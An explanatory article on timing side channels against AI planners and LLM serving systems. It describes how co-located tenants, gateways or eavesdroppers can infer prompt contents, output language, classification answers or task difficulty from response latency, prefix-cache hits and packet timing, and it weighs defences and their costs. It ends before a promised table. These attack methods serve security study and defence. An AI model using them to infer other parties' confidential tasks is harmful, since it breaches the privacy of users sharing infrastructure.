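# Timing Side Channels Between AI Components That Share Infrastructure

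## Where an AI planner's response time comes from and who can observe it

An AI planner is a model, or a component built around one, that turns a goal into steps for itself or other components to carry out. Planners often run on shared machines, where parties who cannot read the plans may still be able to observe how long the planners take. For example, a company might run its planner on one graphics processor (GPU) of a server while an unrelated customer rents the GPU beside it. Both GPUs reach the server's main memory through the same controller, so the customer's reads from that memory slow down when the planner's GPU writes heavily to it. By timing those reads, the customer can tell when the planner starts and stops working, despite being unable to read the planner's memory, send it requests or see its output.

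Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, built this arrangement with ordinary language models in place of the planner. They used only read times to estimate the length of each output from the neighbouring model, and their estimates ranked the outputs by length almost perfectly (a Spearman rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 is perfect). The attack needs a model that moves working data to main memory continuously. A production serving system that did so in bursts gave no usable signal. Even under good conditions, the attack failed on about a third of fresh runs because its software could not tell where one request ended and the next began. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that isolates plan-generation latency, the time between a planner receiving a goal and delivering a plan, as measured by another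 component on the same server, so claims about planners rest on inference from related systems such as this one.

A timing side channel is an unintended leak that lets an observer learn something about the data an operation handles from how long the operation takes. In a covert channel, a sender varies the timing on purpose to pass a message to a partner. In a latency attack, the attacker feeds a system inputs that make it slow. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes timing side channels from latency attacks because someone who exploits a timing channel need not add any work to the system.

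### From goal to plan

The planners discussed here are mostly large language models, which produce text as tokens (words or pieces of words). *Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the path a request takes through a service with many tenants (users, organisations or applications that share the infrastructure). The request first waits in a queue. The serving engine then takes a group of requests in order of arrival and runs the prefill stage, in which the model processes each whole prompt in parallel. This stage computes intermediate results for every token, called "keys" and "values", and produces the first token of output. The decode stage then produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, and more for longer prompts. A decode step involves little arithmetic but has to load all the stored keys and values, so memory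 speed limits how fast it runs.

Engines save work by keeping those keys and values in a prefix cache after a request has finished. A token's keys and values depend on every token before it, so the engine can reuse them for a later prompt only up to the first token that differs. Prefill then covers only the rest of the prompt, and the first output token arrives sooner. If tenants share the cache, one tenant's prompt can speed up another's, and cache attacks exploit this effect.

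A GPU also serves many requests together. Under the older method, static batching, a group stayed together until its longest request finished. Continuous batching lets requests join and leave at each decoding step. In tests on a shared server, *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) found that continuous batching largely protects other users from a deliberately long request, which just occupies its own slot for longer. However, total GPU memory use still had a small but regular effect on everyone's time per token.

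Many services stream their output, sending each token as the model produces it. A client can then measure the time to first token (TTFT) and each inter-token latency, the gap between one token and the next. Without streaming, the client can measure only the total time for the whole reply. Someone who writes the request can work around this by limiting the output length. The experiments in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) ran without streaming and requested only one output token, so the completion time consisted mostly of request handling, prefill and a single decoding step. An observer of somebody else's planner cannot control how much it writes.

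### What the total contains

For a reply of N tokens, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, split the user's wait into the TTFT, which is mostly queueing plus prefill, and the N − 1 gaps that follow. A planner that looks things up before it answers also waits for tools, meaning outside programs such as a search engine or a database. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) counts, for each tool, the latency of one call times the number of calls. Put together:

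$$T = Q + P + \sum_{i=2}^{N} g_i + \sum_{k} n_k \ell_k$$

Here Q is queueing time, P is prefill time, g_i is the gap before token i, n_k is the number of calls to tool k, and ℓ_k is the time each call takes in seconds. In a hypothetical example, a request spends 0.1 seconds in the queue and 0.4 seconds in prefill, and the planner writes a 401-token plan with 25-millisecond gaps and makes one 1.5-second database call. The total is 12 seconds, including 10 seconds of gaps between tokens. Doubling the length of the plan would add about 10 seconds, while doubling the prompt would add perhaps 0.4.

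Many agents work in a loop, and each round adds its own queueing, prefill and decoding time. *SPORK* (2026) describes the usual sequence: the model reasons, writes a complete tool call, sends it, waits for the result, and processes that result in another prefill before it can write more. Adding up these times overstates the total wait when calls run in parallel, but *SPORK* reports that only 15–25% of calls on two benchmarks could have run in parallel with the previous call, so the sum is a fair approximation.

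Within the model's own time, decoding takes far longer than prefill. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured decoding at 91.0–98.6% of that time across all its benchmarks and models, which is why a longer plan adds a much more noticeable delay than a longer prompt.

Studies disagree about how much of the response time comes from tools. *SPORK* calls tool latency dominant, but reports it as 16%, 19% and 37% of total time on three workloads. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model's reasoning takes 40–45% of task time, but much of the rest is spent starting the agent and its software container, which other studies may not count. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) finds that components other than the language model take most of the time, in runs that last from seconds to several hours. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the tasks chosen and in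 when each study starts timing.

Tool time is also very uneven across calls, which an average does not show. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports a mean of 16.8 seconds per tool call. For the agents that ran on Claude, Anthropic's model, 70% of calls took under a second and together made up less than 1% of tool time, while the 4.9% that ran for over a minute made up 92%. Someone who can measure only the total time for such an agent will mostly learn whether it ran one of the slow tools. The length of the plan also affects the total, but a single long test run can have a much larger effect.

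### Whose work each delay reflects

Only some of these terms carry much information about the planner's request. Prefill time depends on the length of the uncached part of the prompt. The number of gaps between output tokens depends on the length of the output, and the tool term depends on which tools the planner chose and what it requested from them.

Queueing time depends largely on other users' requests. So does the gap between tokens, since every decoding step serves a whole batch. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) found that decode time per token rose with the request rate until the server was saturated and then levelled off, while queueing kept taking a growing share of the total. Bali and colleagues put one heavy client and one modest client on SGLang, a popular serving engine, and compared the modest client's delays with those under their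 own scheduler, which limits interference between clients. On plain SGLang, the modest client's first token took 66 times as long to arrive, but the gaps between its tokens were only 1.8 times as long. A slow first token on a busy service is therefore weak evidence about the prompt, while the timing of later tokens is less affected by other users' load.

Prefill belongs partly in both groups. How long it takes depends on the planner's prompt, but also on whether anyone has recently sent a prompt with the same opening and whether other tenants' traffic has since pushed the stored results out of memory.

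The rest of the response time depends on the hardware. A faster GPU shortens both prefill and decoding, and Gu and colleagues point out that memory access patterns, processor caches and memory bandwidth can change the running time even when the number of operations stays fixed.

*LLMVisor* (2026) tries to work out how much GPU time each tenant's request uses, which is difficult because batching couples the requests. This coupling adds noise for a person timing the planner's replies. But if the planner's work lengthens a neighbour's delays, the neighbour can measure that work by timing its own requests.

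### Who can time what

What an observer can infer depends on which of these terms its position exposes.

| Observer | What it can time | What it cannot time or separate |
|---|---|---|
| Peer component awaiting the plan | The whole plan-generation latency; with streaming, also the first token and each gap | Queueing as distinct from prefill; without streaming, any term on its own |
| Another tenant | Its own requests to the same engine, or its own use of a shared processor or memory | The planner's request directly; whose work caused a given delay |
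| Model or tool provider | Model provider: every stage of inference and the pauses between requests. Tool provider: calls to its own tool and the pauses between them | Model provider: the separate steps that fill a pause. Tool provider: calls to anyone else's tools |
| Gateway that forwards requests | The departure of each request, its first token and every later gap, for all the traffic it carries | Queueing as distinct from prefill inside the engine |
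| Network eavesdropper | The passage of encrypted packets in each direction | Events inside the server, except through their effect on packets |

*Astraea* (2025) describes a design in which a core planner model directs several other models and tools, each of which may receive only its own step. If the planner finishes the whole plan before handing out any work, the time a peer waits also reflects the steps sent to the others, so the peer could learn something about the plan that its own step doesn't reveal.

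Another tenant has the most indirect view. It needs a resource that slows down or speeds up for both parties, such as a common queue, a prefix cache or the memory controller in Song and colleagues' experiment. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of threats, lists batching windows and cache hits as timing leaks.

Providers can time an agent with less noise than they could time a person. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) explains that the software around an agent sends its next request as soon as it has processed the last reply. In the agent traces it cites, the median interval between requests was close to zero, compared with two to five seconds for human users. A model provider can therefore use the pauses between requests to measure how long the agent's tools take. A tool provider can use them to measure the time the model spends on prefill and decoding, plus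 the time taken by any other tools called in between. The model provider normally handles the text of the plan anyway, so timing adds little to what it could already know, except about work on the customer's side. A tool provider receives only the calls, so the pauses give it information about reasoning that it cannot otherwise inspect.

Yan and Zhang propose a software defence at the gateway that delays the stream of tokens so that a cached prompt looks like an uncached one. A gateway that can delay every token can also record when each one arrived. A network eavesdropper gets the same timings less precisely, because network delays vary.

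### Origins in cryptography and cloud computing

Research on such leaks began with cryptographic keys. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) analyzes a standard calculation that processes a secret key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication whenever a bit is 1. An attacker who knows the first few bits can compute how long those steps should take for each message, subtract that from the measured total, and try both values for the next bit. The correct value usually leaves less unexplained variation, and with 250 timings per test it did so in 2,168 of 2,450 trials. Repeating the procedure yields the whole key, and a passive eavesdropper could collect the timings.

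Kocher treated timing attacks as a problem of detecting a signal in noise, and observed that the number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of the noise. If 1,000 timings are enough when the times vary by 10 milliseconds, the attacker needs about ten million when random delays vary by one second. Kocher also observed that the attack needs many timings of operations that use the same secret, so it does not work against a system that picks a new secret exponent for each operation. A planner that handles each goal once is closer to that case than to a server with a fixed key.

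Brumley and Boneh (2003), in *Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical*, recovered the private key of a web server that used OpenSSL, a common encryption library, by timing its responses to about a million queries over about two hours. Many people had assumed that a busy server's other work would mask such timings. The attack worked from another building with three routers in between, and also between two processes or two virtual machines on a single computer. A timing difference of about one millisecond was enough. Repeated sampling removed the network noise, so random interference protects only against an observer who cannot repeat the measurement.

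In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) investigated whether an attacker could get onto the same physical server as a chosen target. On Amazon's EC2 cloud, renting a few dollars' worth of virtual machines gave a 40% chance of success in some scenarios. Once there, the attacker's program filled the processor's cache with its own data, waited, and timed how long the data took to read back. A slow read meant that a neighbour had been active. These read times rose with the number of requests reaching a neighbouring web server. On a private test machine, they also revealed when a neighbour pressed keys, which earlier attackers had needed a network tap to learn.

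Ristenpart and colleagues thought cryptographic keys would be harder to steal this way, partly because the cloud moved programs between processor cores and other customers added load. Coarse signals, such as bursts of activity, revealed fewer bits but were more reliable in noisy conditions. Whether a language model is generating text, and for how long, is one such signal. Song and colleagues detected it in much the same way, by timing reads of the attacker's own memory.

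## Three views on whether response time needs protecting

An operator who learns that other parties may be able to time its planner has to decide how much to do about it. The operator could treat every response time as confidential unless someone has shown it to be harmless. It could leave timing alone and fix leaks that are easier to exploit, such as readable logs. Or it could protect only the timings that measurably reveal a valuable secret. Few people or companies have argued for any of these positions in full, so the case for each comes partly from threat lists, severity ratings and choices about defences.

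### Treat timing as confidential by default

The document closest to this position is *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. Three writers for Crew Scaler, a US organisation awaiting non-profit status, prepared it in response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency. It does not carry NIST's authority.

Several of its entries concern response times. One warns that very fast operations suggest small inputs and slow ones suggest large or sensitive inputs. Another concerns batching windows, the short periods when a server holds requests to process them together. An observer could use response times to infer how large a batch was and something about its contents. A slow reply could also reveal a cache miss, and therefore a new or uncommon query. The entry most closely related to planning says that if one type of query takes ten times as long as usual, the agent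 is doing complex reasoning or calling tools.

Other entries describe the possible harm. In a medical system whose agents coordinate through shared memory, an observer could guess the kind of diagnosis from seeing the cardiology agent start after radiology and before pathology. The suggested defences include separate trace records for each tenant, random noise in recorded timings, and dummy operations that keep access patterns uniform. These entries fit a rule of confidentiality by default because they set no minimum strength or value for a signal to count as a leak.

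The way the writers compiled the list limits how far readers can rely on it. They started from an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, then prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each component and explain how each threat differed from those facing a single agent. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI reviewed them for plausibility, and the team revised or removed those that seemed redundant, wrong or out of scope. The published list has 193 main items. The last stage, a literature search on each threat, was still under way at publication.

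The timing entries cite other literature but report no measurements. They claim that a leak is possible but don't estimate the delay or how often an observer would guess correctly. The requirement to find something specific to multi-agent systems also produced some odd results. The batching entry contrasts batched replies with unbatched ones, and the cache entry contrasts cached results with fresh computation, but both contrasts apply equally to a single agent. The entry on slow queries assumes an attacker who can read the GPU's internal traces, and such an attacker can probably see much more than response time.

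The paper also scores 16 security frameworks on how well they cover the listed threats, using a three-point scale. Coverage of data leakage averaged 1.34, below the expected minimum of 2. A developer who follows standard guidance could miss many of these leaks, although a low score matters only if the listed threats are real.

A better argument for a default rule is that designers are poor at predicting which secrets will affect timing. Language models need more tokens for some languages than for others, so translation time depends partly on the language. *Time Will Tell* (2024) showed that attackers who timed replies over a network could identify the output language with 75–83% success. When the model's task was to classify a text, they could identify the class it had chosen with 75% success. A designer who listed the service's secrets in advance could easily have missed both.

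Designers may also misjudge what others on the same infrastructure can reach. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) examined commercial services from the outside and reported that Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI shared caches to cut costs, which made them susceptible to timing attacks. *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* (Jungco, 2026) reports a more recent case in ordinary cloud software. Researchers planted a login token in one program on Cloudflare's live servers and read it from another program on the same machine. Their attack used side channels in the processor and extracted up to 12 bits per second, a rate at which a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds. The researchers controlled both programs, and Cloudflare says it has since mitigated the technique. Even so, an operator who had relied entirely on the separation between customers would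 have had no other protection.

Under a default rule, the operator has to show that a timing is harmless before exposing it, which protects channels that nobody has studied yet. The rule is difficult to carry out because an operator can deny a component access to a log file, but a component that waits for a plan can always detect when the plan arrives. The operator can only make the arrival time less informative, for example by holding back quick plans until slower ones would have finished, which slows the system.

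### Work on easier leaks first

Official severity ratings give some support to people who consider timing a low priority. A flaw in vLLM, an open-source serving engine, let an attacker check guesses about other users' prompts by timing the first token (CVE-2025-46570). MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025) rates the flaw 2.6 out of 10, which counts as low. Red Hat's 2025 tracker entry of the same title also rates it low.

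The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which adds a figure for impact to a figure for ease of exploitation and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. With the ratings in the record, the calculation is:

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times 0.22 \approx 1.41$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.44 \times 0.62 \times 0.62 \approx 1.18$$

The total is 2.59, which rounds up to 2.6. The 0.22 stands for a low loss of confidentiality. The 0.85 means that the attacker can work over a network, and the 0.44 means that the attack is complex. The first 0.62 means that the attacker needs some access to the service, such as an ordinary account, and the second means that the attack works only after another user does something.

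The score depends heavily on the assessors' judgement that little confidentiality is at stake. If they had rated that loss as high, the 0.22 would become 0.56 and the score would be 4.8, which is medium. The record gives no reason for choosing "low". That rating seems right if an attacker confirms that someone used a stock phrase, but less so if the attacker confirms a patient's diagnosis.

A low rating also doesn't mean the signal was weak. Corgea's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, a copy of the security advisory, includes test results from a single machine. When only one token matched, timing barely separated cache hits from misses (a score of 0.571, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With eight matching tokens, the score was 0.99.

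MITRE's record also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. CISA added the assessment about an hour and a half after the record appeared, so it is weak evidence about what attackers did later.

The strongest argument for giving timing a low priority is that other leaks expose more data, a comparison none of these ratings makes. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* supplies much of the material for it. Message queues often keep failed messages in full, including the user's data. Monitoring pages that reveal which agents call which tools are often open to anyone on the internal network. Some planners save complete plans to a log or send them to other agents. Someone who obtains the saved plan for a quarterly financial review learns which agents take part, which tools they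 run and in what order, while timing the planner might reveal only that the plan was long. An operator with one week to spend on security should restrict access to saved plans before working on timing.

This argument is weaker once the operator has restricted access to the logs. It is also weak for observers who could never read the logs, such as an unrelated tenant on the same server.

Companies' behaviour supports the low-priority position less than the ratings do. Cloudflare's March 2024 post, *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, assesses an attack that reconstructed chatbot replies from the sizes of encrypted packets. The leak concerned size, but the assessment shows how a company reasons about a similar risk. Cloudflare had several reasons to doubt the threat. The attacker needed to intercept the victim's traffic and could not check a reconstructed reply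 against the real one. Even under ideal conditions, the attack reconstructed only 29% of replies and inferred the topic of 55%. Accuracy varied widely when Cloudflare tried other prompts and models, and the company had seen no attacks apart from the researchers' tests. It still warned against underestimating the risk and padded the messages immediately. Its conclusion that customers faced no further risk applied only after that fix.

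Meta responded less favorably to an earlier report. *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that the time taken by one operation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library developed by Meta, varied with the data. Meta accepted the issue as valid and said it might make changes. It also told the researchers that their report "falls below the bar for a monetary reward", though such a decision is only a rough guide to how much harm a company expects.

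Starting in June 2025, McDonald and Bar Or notified 28 providers of the attack described in *Whisper Leak* (2025), in which an eavesdropper could infer the topic of a conversation from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. By November, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had made fixes, but some companies have refused to act. Microsoft, where both researchers work, rated the risk as moderate. That is higher than the rating for the vLLM flaw, perhaps because an eavesdropper needs neither an account with the service nor a guess at the prompt.

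Other providers declined to make changes, "citing various rationales", and several never replied. McDonald and Bar Or don't name these companies or give their reasons, so it is unclear whether the companies doubted the attack, objected to the cost or thought they already had enough protection.

### Protect where the secret and the signal justify it

Selective protection means comparing the harm that a defence would prevent with the cost of the defence. An operator should protect a timing when:

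$$r \, p \, V > C$$

V is the harm if the secret gets out, p is the chance that an observer infers it from timing within a year, r is the fraction of p that the defence removes, and C is the yearly cost of the defence, including the value of lost speed.

Suppose a company's planner is preparing a takeover bid. Exposure of the plan would cost $2 million, the yearly chance of exposure through timing is 1%, and a defence would remove 80% of that risk. The defence is then worth up to $16,000 a year. For a planner that orders office lunches, where exposure would cost $1,000, the same defence is worth up to $8 a year. Blanket protection would cover both planners. Someone who considers timing a low priority could accept these figures and still object that the money would prevent more harm elsewhere. If a badly secured log has a 5% yearly chance of exposing the takeover plan, and spending $16,000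 on securing it would remove 80% of that risk, the spending would prevent $80,000 of expected harm.

McDonald and Bar Or's choice of defence comes close to this position. They acknowledge that sending data at a constant rate gives strong protection, but prefer to insert dummy packets at random intervals because users then receive tokens at full speed. This typically raises traffic to two or three times the normal volume, but McDonald and Bar Or consider bandwidth less of a constraint for providers than delay or computing power. They also accept incomplete protection. After testing random padding on a model hosted by Microsoft, they judged that the remaining leak probably posed no practical risk under current techniques, but warned that better attacks could change this.

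They are selective about the method of protection, but they would add dummy packets to every conversation, however sensitive or trivial. Other researchers limit what they try to hide. Yan and Zhang's gateway defence hides whether a prompt was already in the cache, and *Time Will Tell* proposes changes to the tokenizer, the serving system and the prompt that would stop particular attributes, such as the output language, from leaking.

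Protecting only the responses that contain secrets can reveal which responses contain them. If a company releases only its takeover plans after exactly 30 seconds, an observer who sees a 30-second reply can infer that a takeover plan has just gone out. The company has to hold enough ordinary plans to the same 30 seconds to hide the sensitive ones, which loses some of the time that selective protection was meant to save.

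The operator may also struggle to estimate the values in the formula, because a customer knows what its secrets are worth, while the provider is better placed to know what other tenants can measure. A provider could offer protected replies as a paid option, but customers can only choose sensibly if the provider tells them about the leak. The value of p can also change. McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers kept improving as they trained on more data, so a signal that seems too weak to exploit this year may become exploitable later.

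### Where the views part

Supporters of the three positions disagree mainly about what response time reveals, who can observe it, whether the signal can still be detected when it is noisy and rare, and what trade-offs hiding it requires.

A single response time reveals little information. If an observer can distinguish k durations, one observation provides at most log₂ k bits, so sixteen durations provide at most four bits. That is far less than the text of a plan, which favours giving timing a low priority. But one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company is preparing a takeover, and a streamed reply gives the observer hundreds of timings. The amount of information therefore matters less than whether the durations match categories that someone wants to keep secret.

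The three views also differ on who can observe the response time. People who favor a default rule assume that every response time has a potential observer. People who rank timing low can point out that the observers best placed to measure it, such as the component awaiting the plan or the company running the model, can usually read at least part of the plan anyway. Other tenants and network eavesdroppers usually can't, and timing may be their only source of information. Selective protection requires the operator to find out which of these observers it faces. A company that rents a whole server has no other tenants, but someone could still watch its network link.

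Laboratory tests often have less noise than a busy live service. Rare targets also produce many false alarms. If only one plan in 1,000 concerns a takeover, a test that wrongly flags a few per cent of ordinary plans will produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Supporters of a default rule can cite Brumley and Boneh, who overcame noise by repeating their measurements. Repetition helps an attacker much more if the planner returns to the same confidential goal every night than if it handles each goal once.

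All three positions support protection that is as easy to adopt as Cloudflare's padding, which needed no changes to customers' software. Hiding time is usually more burdensome. The Claude coding agents in the *TraceLab* study, for example, made many tool calls that took under a second and a few that took over a minute. To make every call look alike from outside, an operator would have to stretch each short call to more than a minute, at least 60 times its original length. Hardly anyone would accept that delay for every agent, so even an operator who treats timing as confidential by default will have to let some differences show.

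## What planning time reveals about the task

Response time reveals something about a task only if the task's content affects how many tokens the planner writes and the number of tokens affects how long the planner takes. An observer can then estimate the token count from the response time and use that count to guess something about the task. On a quiet server the estimated token count is close to exact, and most of the uncertainty comes from guessing about the task.

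### From seconds to tokens

On a lightly loaded machine, each output token takes about as long as the last. When the planner calls no tools, the earlier formula for response time therefore simplifies to a straight line:

$$T \approx a + bN$$

A reply takes about a + bN seconds, where a is the time spent on queueing and prefill, b is the time per token and N is the number of tokens. Anyone who can send requests to the same model can measure a and b, then estimate N for somebody else's reply from how long it took. If a is 0.5 seconds and b is 0.02 seconds, a reply that took 20.5 seconds contained about 1,000 tokens.

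*Time Will Tell* reports correlations of at least 0.987 between token count and generation time for four open models on a local machine. For GPT-4o, which the researchers reached through OpenAI's public interface, the correlation was only 0.37, so length accounted for about 14% of the variation in time. They suggest several causes, including network congestion, other customers' requests and speculative decoding, in which a faster method guesses several tokens and the main model checks them together. Speculative decoding produces predictable text faster, so two replies with the same number of tokens can take different times.

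An observer may not need to have measured the copy of the model it is spying on. Song and colleagues learned the relationship between duration and length from one running copy and applied it to a fresh one.

Many models also write reasoning before the answer, and these tokens take time whether or not the customer can see them. The amount varies greatly between models. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on providers' usage records, that Gemini 3.1 Pro produced about eight reasoning tokens for every visible one, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced none on the same kind of work. At that ratio, visible text would account for only about a ninth of Gemini's decoding time.

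Hidden reasoning makes timing more useful to a component that is waiting for a plan. The component can estimate from the delay how many tokens the planner wrote, then subtract the tokens in the plan it receives. Suppose the planner in the example above returns a 300-token plan after 40.5 seconds. It wrote about 2,000 tokens in that time, so about 1,700 of them were hidden. The component learns how much the planner deliberated, which may not be clear from the plan.

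Retries and tool calls make it less reliable to convert planning time into a token count. A planner that writes an invalid plan and starts again takes time to generate tokens that it never sends out. A database search adds time without adding tokens, so an observer who ignored this would mistake a ten-second search for 500 tokens of reasoning.

If the task affects the response time only through the number of tokens, a result from information theory limits what timing can reveal:

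$$I(X;T) \le I(X;N)$$

X is the task, and I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Timing then reveals no more about the task than an exact token count would. It can reveal more when the planner calls tools, because the planner might write two equally long plans and call a slow tool for only one of them.

### Languages and yes-or-no answers

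*Time Will Tell*, an early test from 2024, shows what an observer can do with token counts and with times used in their place.

Its translation experiments used the models Tower, M2M100 and MBart50. The attacker first requested 1,000 translations into each candidate language and recorded two ratios. The first was output bytes per token, which is lower for languages that need more tokens. The second was output bytes per input byte, which varies because the same sentence takes up more space in some languages. The attacker then observed 50 requests from a user who always translated from English into the same language, and chose the language whose ratios best matched those requests.

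In the timing version, a client in Ohio sent sentences to a server in Oregon. The attacker subtracted the network delay and used the remaining time instead of the token count. The server handled one request at a time and returned each translation in one piece. The attacker guessed correctly an average of 83.2% of the time for Tower, 75.8% for M2M100 and 81.3% for MBart50. These averages were within 1.5 percentage points of the results from exact token counts. A random guess among the nine to twelve candidates would be correct about 8–11% of the time.

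The attacker was always correct about Chinese and Russian but had trouble telling related languages apart. On MBart50, only 34% of its guesses of Portuguese were correct.

Timing explains only part of these results. The attacker also knew the sizes of the input and output, which encryption did not conceal. On Tower, the ratio of output size to input size, which requires no timing, gave about 70% success alone, and adding the token count raised this to 82.5%. The attacker also relied on seeing many requests, since success on Tower fell to 48% with only one. A co-located component that can measure time but not message sizes could not calculate either ratio, so the translation results apply more to network eavesdroppers than to components that share a server.

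The classification experiments are closer to a planner's situation because the attacker guessed from a single reply. The models sorted texts into two classes and then explained their choices, and the explanations for one class were often longer. For example, Gemma2-9B wrote more when it decided that two arguments were not similar. The attacker collected 100 replies for each class and fitted a cut-off length that increased with the size of the input. It then guessed the class by checking whether a reply was longer or shorter than the cut-off.

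How well this worked depended on the examples the application's developer put in the prompt. When the examples for both classes had equally long explanations, guesses of Gemma2-9B's answer based on exact token counts were right 63–67% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. The researchers then chose examples with long explanations for the class that the model already tended to explain at greater length, which raised the success rate by an average of 15%.

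The timing attack's success rate of about 75% comes from these more favourable prompts. On Gemma2-9B, the detailed results average 75.8% over twelve tasks, although the paper's introduction gives 79.7%. Success on individual tasks ranged from 43.5%, which is worse than chance, to 93.9%. The attack reached 74.7% against GPT-4o over the internet, despite the weak correlation between length and time. The attacker sent its own requests every minute to track changes in the service's speed.

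These results show that a single delay can reveal a yes-or-no answer as well as how long the work took, but only if the observer knows the question and has collected labelled examples in advance, and the two answers happen to differ in length. *Time Will Tell* gives developers a similar test: a sensitive attribute is at risk if changing it measurably shifts the distribution of token counts.

The models in these experiments did not write long hidden reasoning before they answered. In a model that does, reasoning time would probably obscure the small timing differences between languages. The effect on classification is harder to predict, since a model might reason longer before one answer than before the other.

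### Later tests of length and timing

Fairoze and colleagues tested newer models and found that response length can depend on information that has nothing to do with the request. They gave six models a one-digit secret together with ordinary requests from real users, then trained a program to guess the digit from statistics on response length. Its accuracy ranged from 22.5% for GPT-5.4 nano to 68.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 10% for random guessing. When they shuffled the labels during training, accuracy fell to chance, so the program had not simply exploited a flaw in the procedure.

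A planner with confidential data in its prompt might therefore reveal some of it through the length of an unrelated plan. The experiment tested an easier case, because the secret had only ten possible values, all of which had appeared in training, and Fairoze and colleagues measured length directly from the text rather than estimating it from response time. At 50 tokens a second, a difference of five tokens changes the response time by a tenth of a second, which an observer could easily miss on a busy service.

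Song and colleagues used generation time to infer whether a model had refused a query. Refusals are often shorter than answers, so they take less time to generate. The method fails on models that answer forbidden prompts at full length.

A streamed reply can also reveal information through features other than its total length. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports 67.4% accuracy in sorting prompts into six categories from response packets alone. This accuracy came mostly from how the data was divided into packets and how the packets were spaced, rather than from the amount of data.

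### Difficulty and inefficient reasoning

A planner's delay might reveal how difficult its task is, even to an observer who doesn't know what the task is about. This could be useful to a competitor. For example, if a company's planner usually finishes in seconds but spends an hour on one goal, something unusual may be happening.

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found that models generated longer outputs for harder problems. They studied 1,500 problems in competitive programming, mathematics and logic, and estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it.

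This measure describes what is difficult for models, which is not always what people find difficult. Its rank correlation with the official problem ratings was 0.55 in programming, and its correlation with the published difficulty levels was 0.42 in mathematics. A planner might spend a long time on a trivial request that it handles badly and little time on an important decision that is routine for it.

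The length of a model's reasoning can also be a poor measure of how hard a problem is for that model. Gjølbye and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reasoning models spent thousands of unnecessary tokens on easy problems and gave too little thought to hard ones. An observer who judged difficulty by time would think the easy problems harder than they were and the hard ones easier.

In their own experiment, they recorded the model's internal state as it generated text and treated the successive states as a path. A path is direct if it ends far from its starting point relative to the distance travelled. After they adjusted for length, harder programming problems had more direct paths in reasoning models, with a median correlation of 0.41, while comparable models without reasoning training showed almost no relationship (−0.04). The reasoning models' internal states therefore contained information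 about difficulty that the length of the text did not, and an observer who could only time the model could not use it.

### Agents that plan in steps

An agent that keeps revising its plan may not finish planning at any single moment. Observers can measure how long the whole task takes, and studies of agents give some idea of what this time includes.

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) timed agents that operate desktop software through the mouse and keyboard. One of them, Agent S2, takes a screenshot and asks a large model to plan the next step. A smaller model finds the right place on the screen, the agent acts, and the large model then checks whether the action worked ("reflection"). On 39 tasks, planning and reflection together took 76–96% of the total time, depending on the application, so anyone timing this agent is mostly measuring those two stages.

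However, prefill took up most of the time in these planning calls. At every step, the agent sent the model its whole history, including earlier screenshots, so prompts kept growing. The agents described earlier instead spent over 90% of their model time on decoding. Abhyankar and colleagues expect decoding to become the bottleneck when systems store and reuse the history and write longer reasoning. These two practices probably explain much of the difference.

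Growing prompts mean that the total time increases faster than the number of steps. If step k takes c + dk seconds, n steps take:

$$T = cn + \frac{d\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

If c is 20 seconds and d is one second (both made-up values), ten steps take 255 seconds and fifty steps take 2,275 seconds, almost nine times as long. An observer who knew c and d could work out the number of steps, but that number would include unnecessary steps, and Abhyankar and colleagues found many of those.

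One agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which a person with basic computer skills could do in under 30 seconds. Another agent, GTA1, tried to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome and failed after reaching its limit of 100 steps, 72 of them in loops. In the worst loop, the planner correctly tried to open the list of search engines, but the smaller model kept choosing the wrong part of the screen. This took 27 minutes. An observer who saw only the delay could have wrongly concluded that the goal was complicated. Among failed tasks that ran for more than 50 steps, such loops accounted for 66% of the steps.

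Retries can also run in parallel. At each step, GTA1 requests four candidate actions at once and repeats any invalid call up to three times. An outside observer sees a single wait, as long as the slowest of the four requests, and can't tell whether a hard decision or a repeated call caused it.

Despite such waste, average times rise with difficulty. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three teams of agents work independently on each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark with three levels of difficulty. The table shows the teams' average times and numbers of steps.

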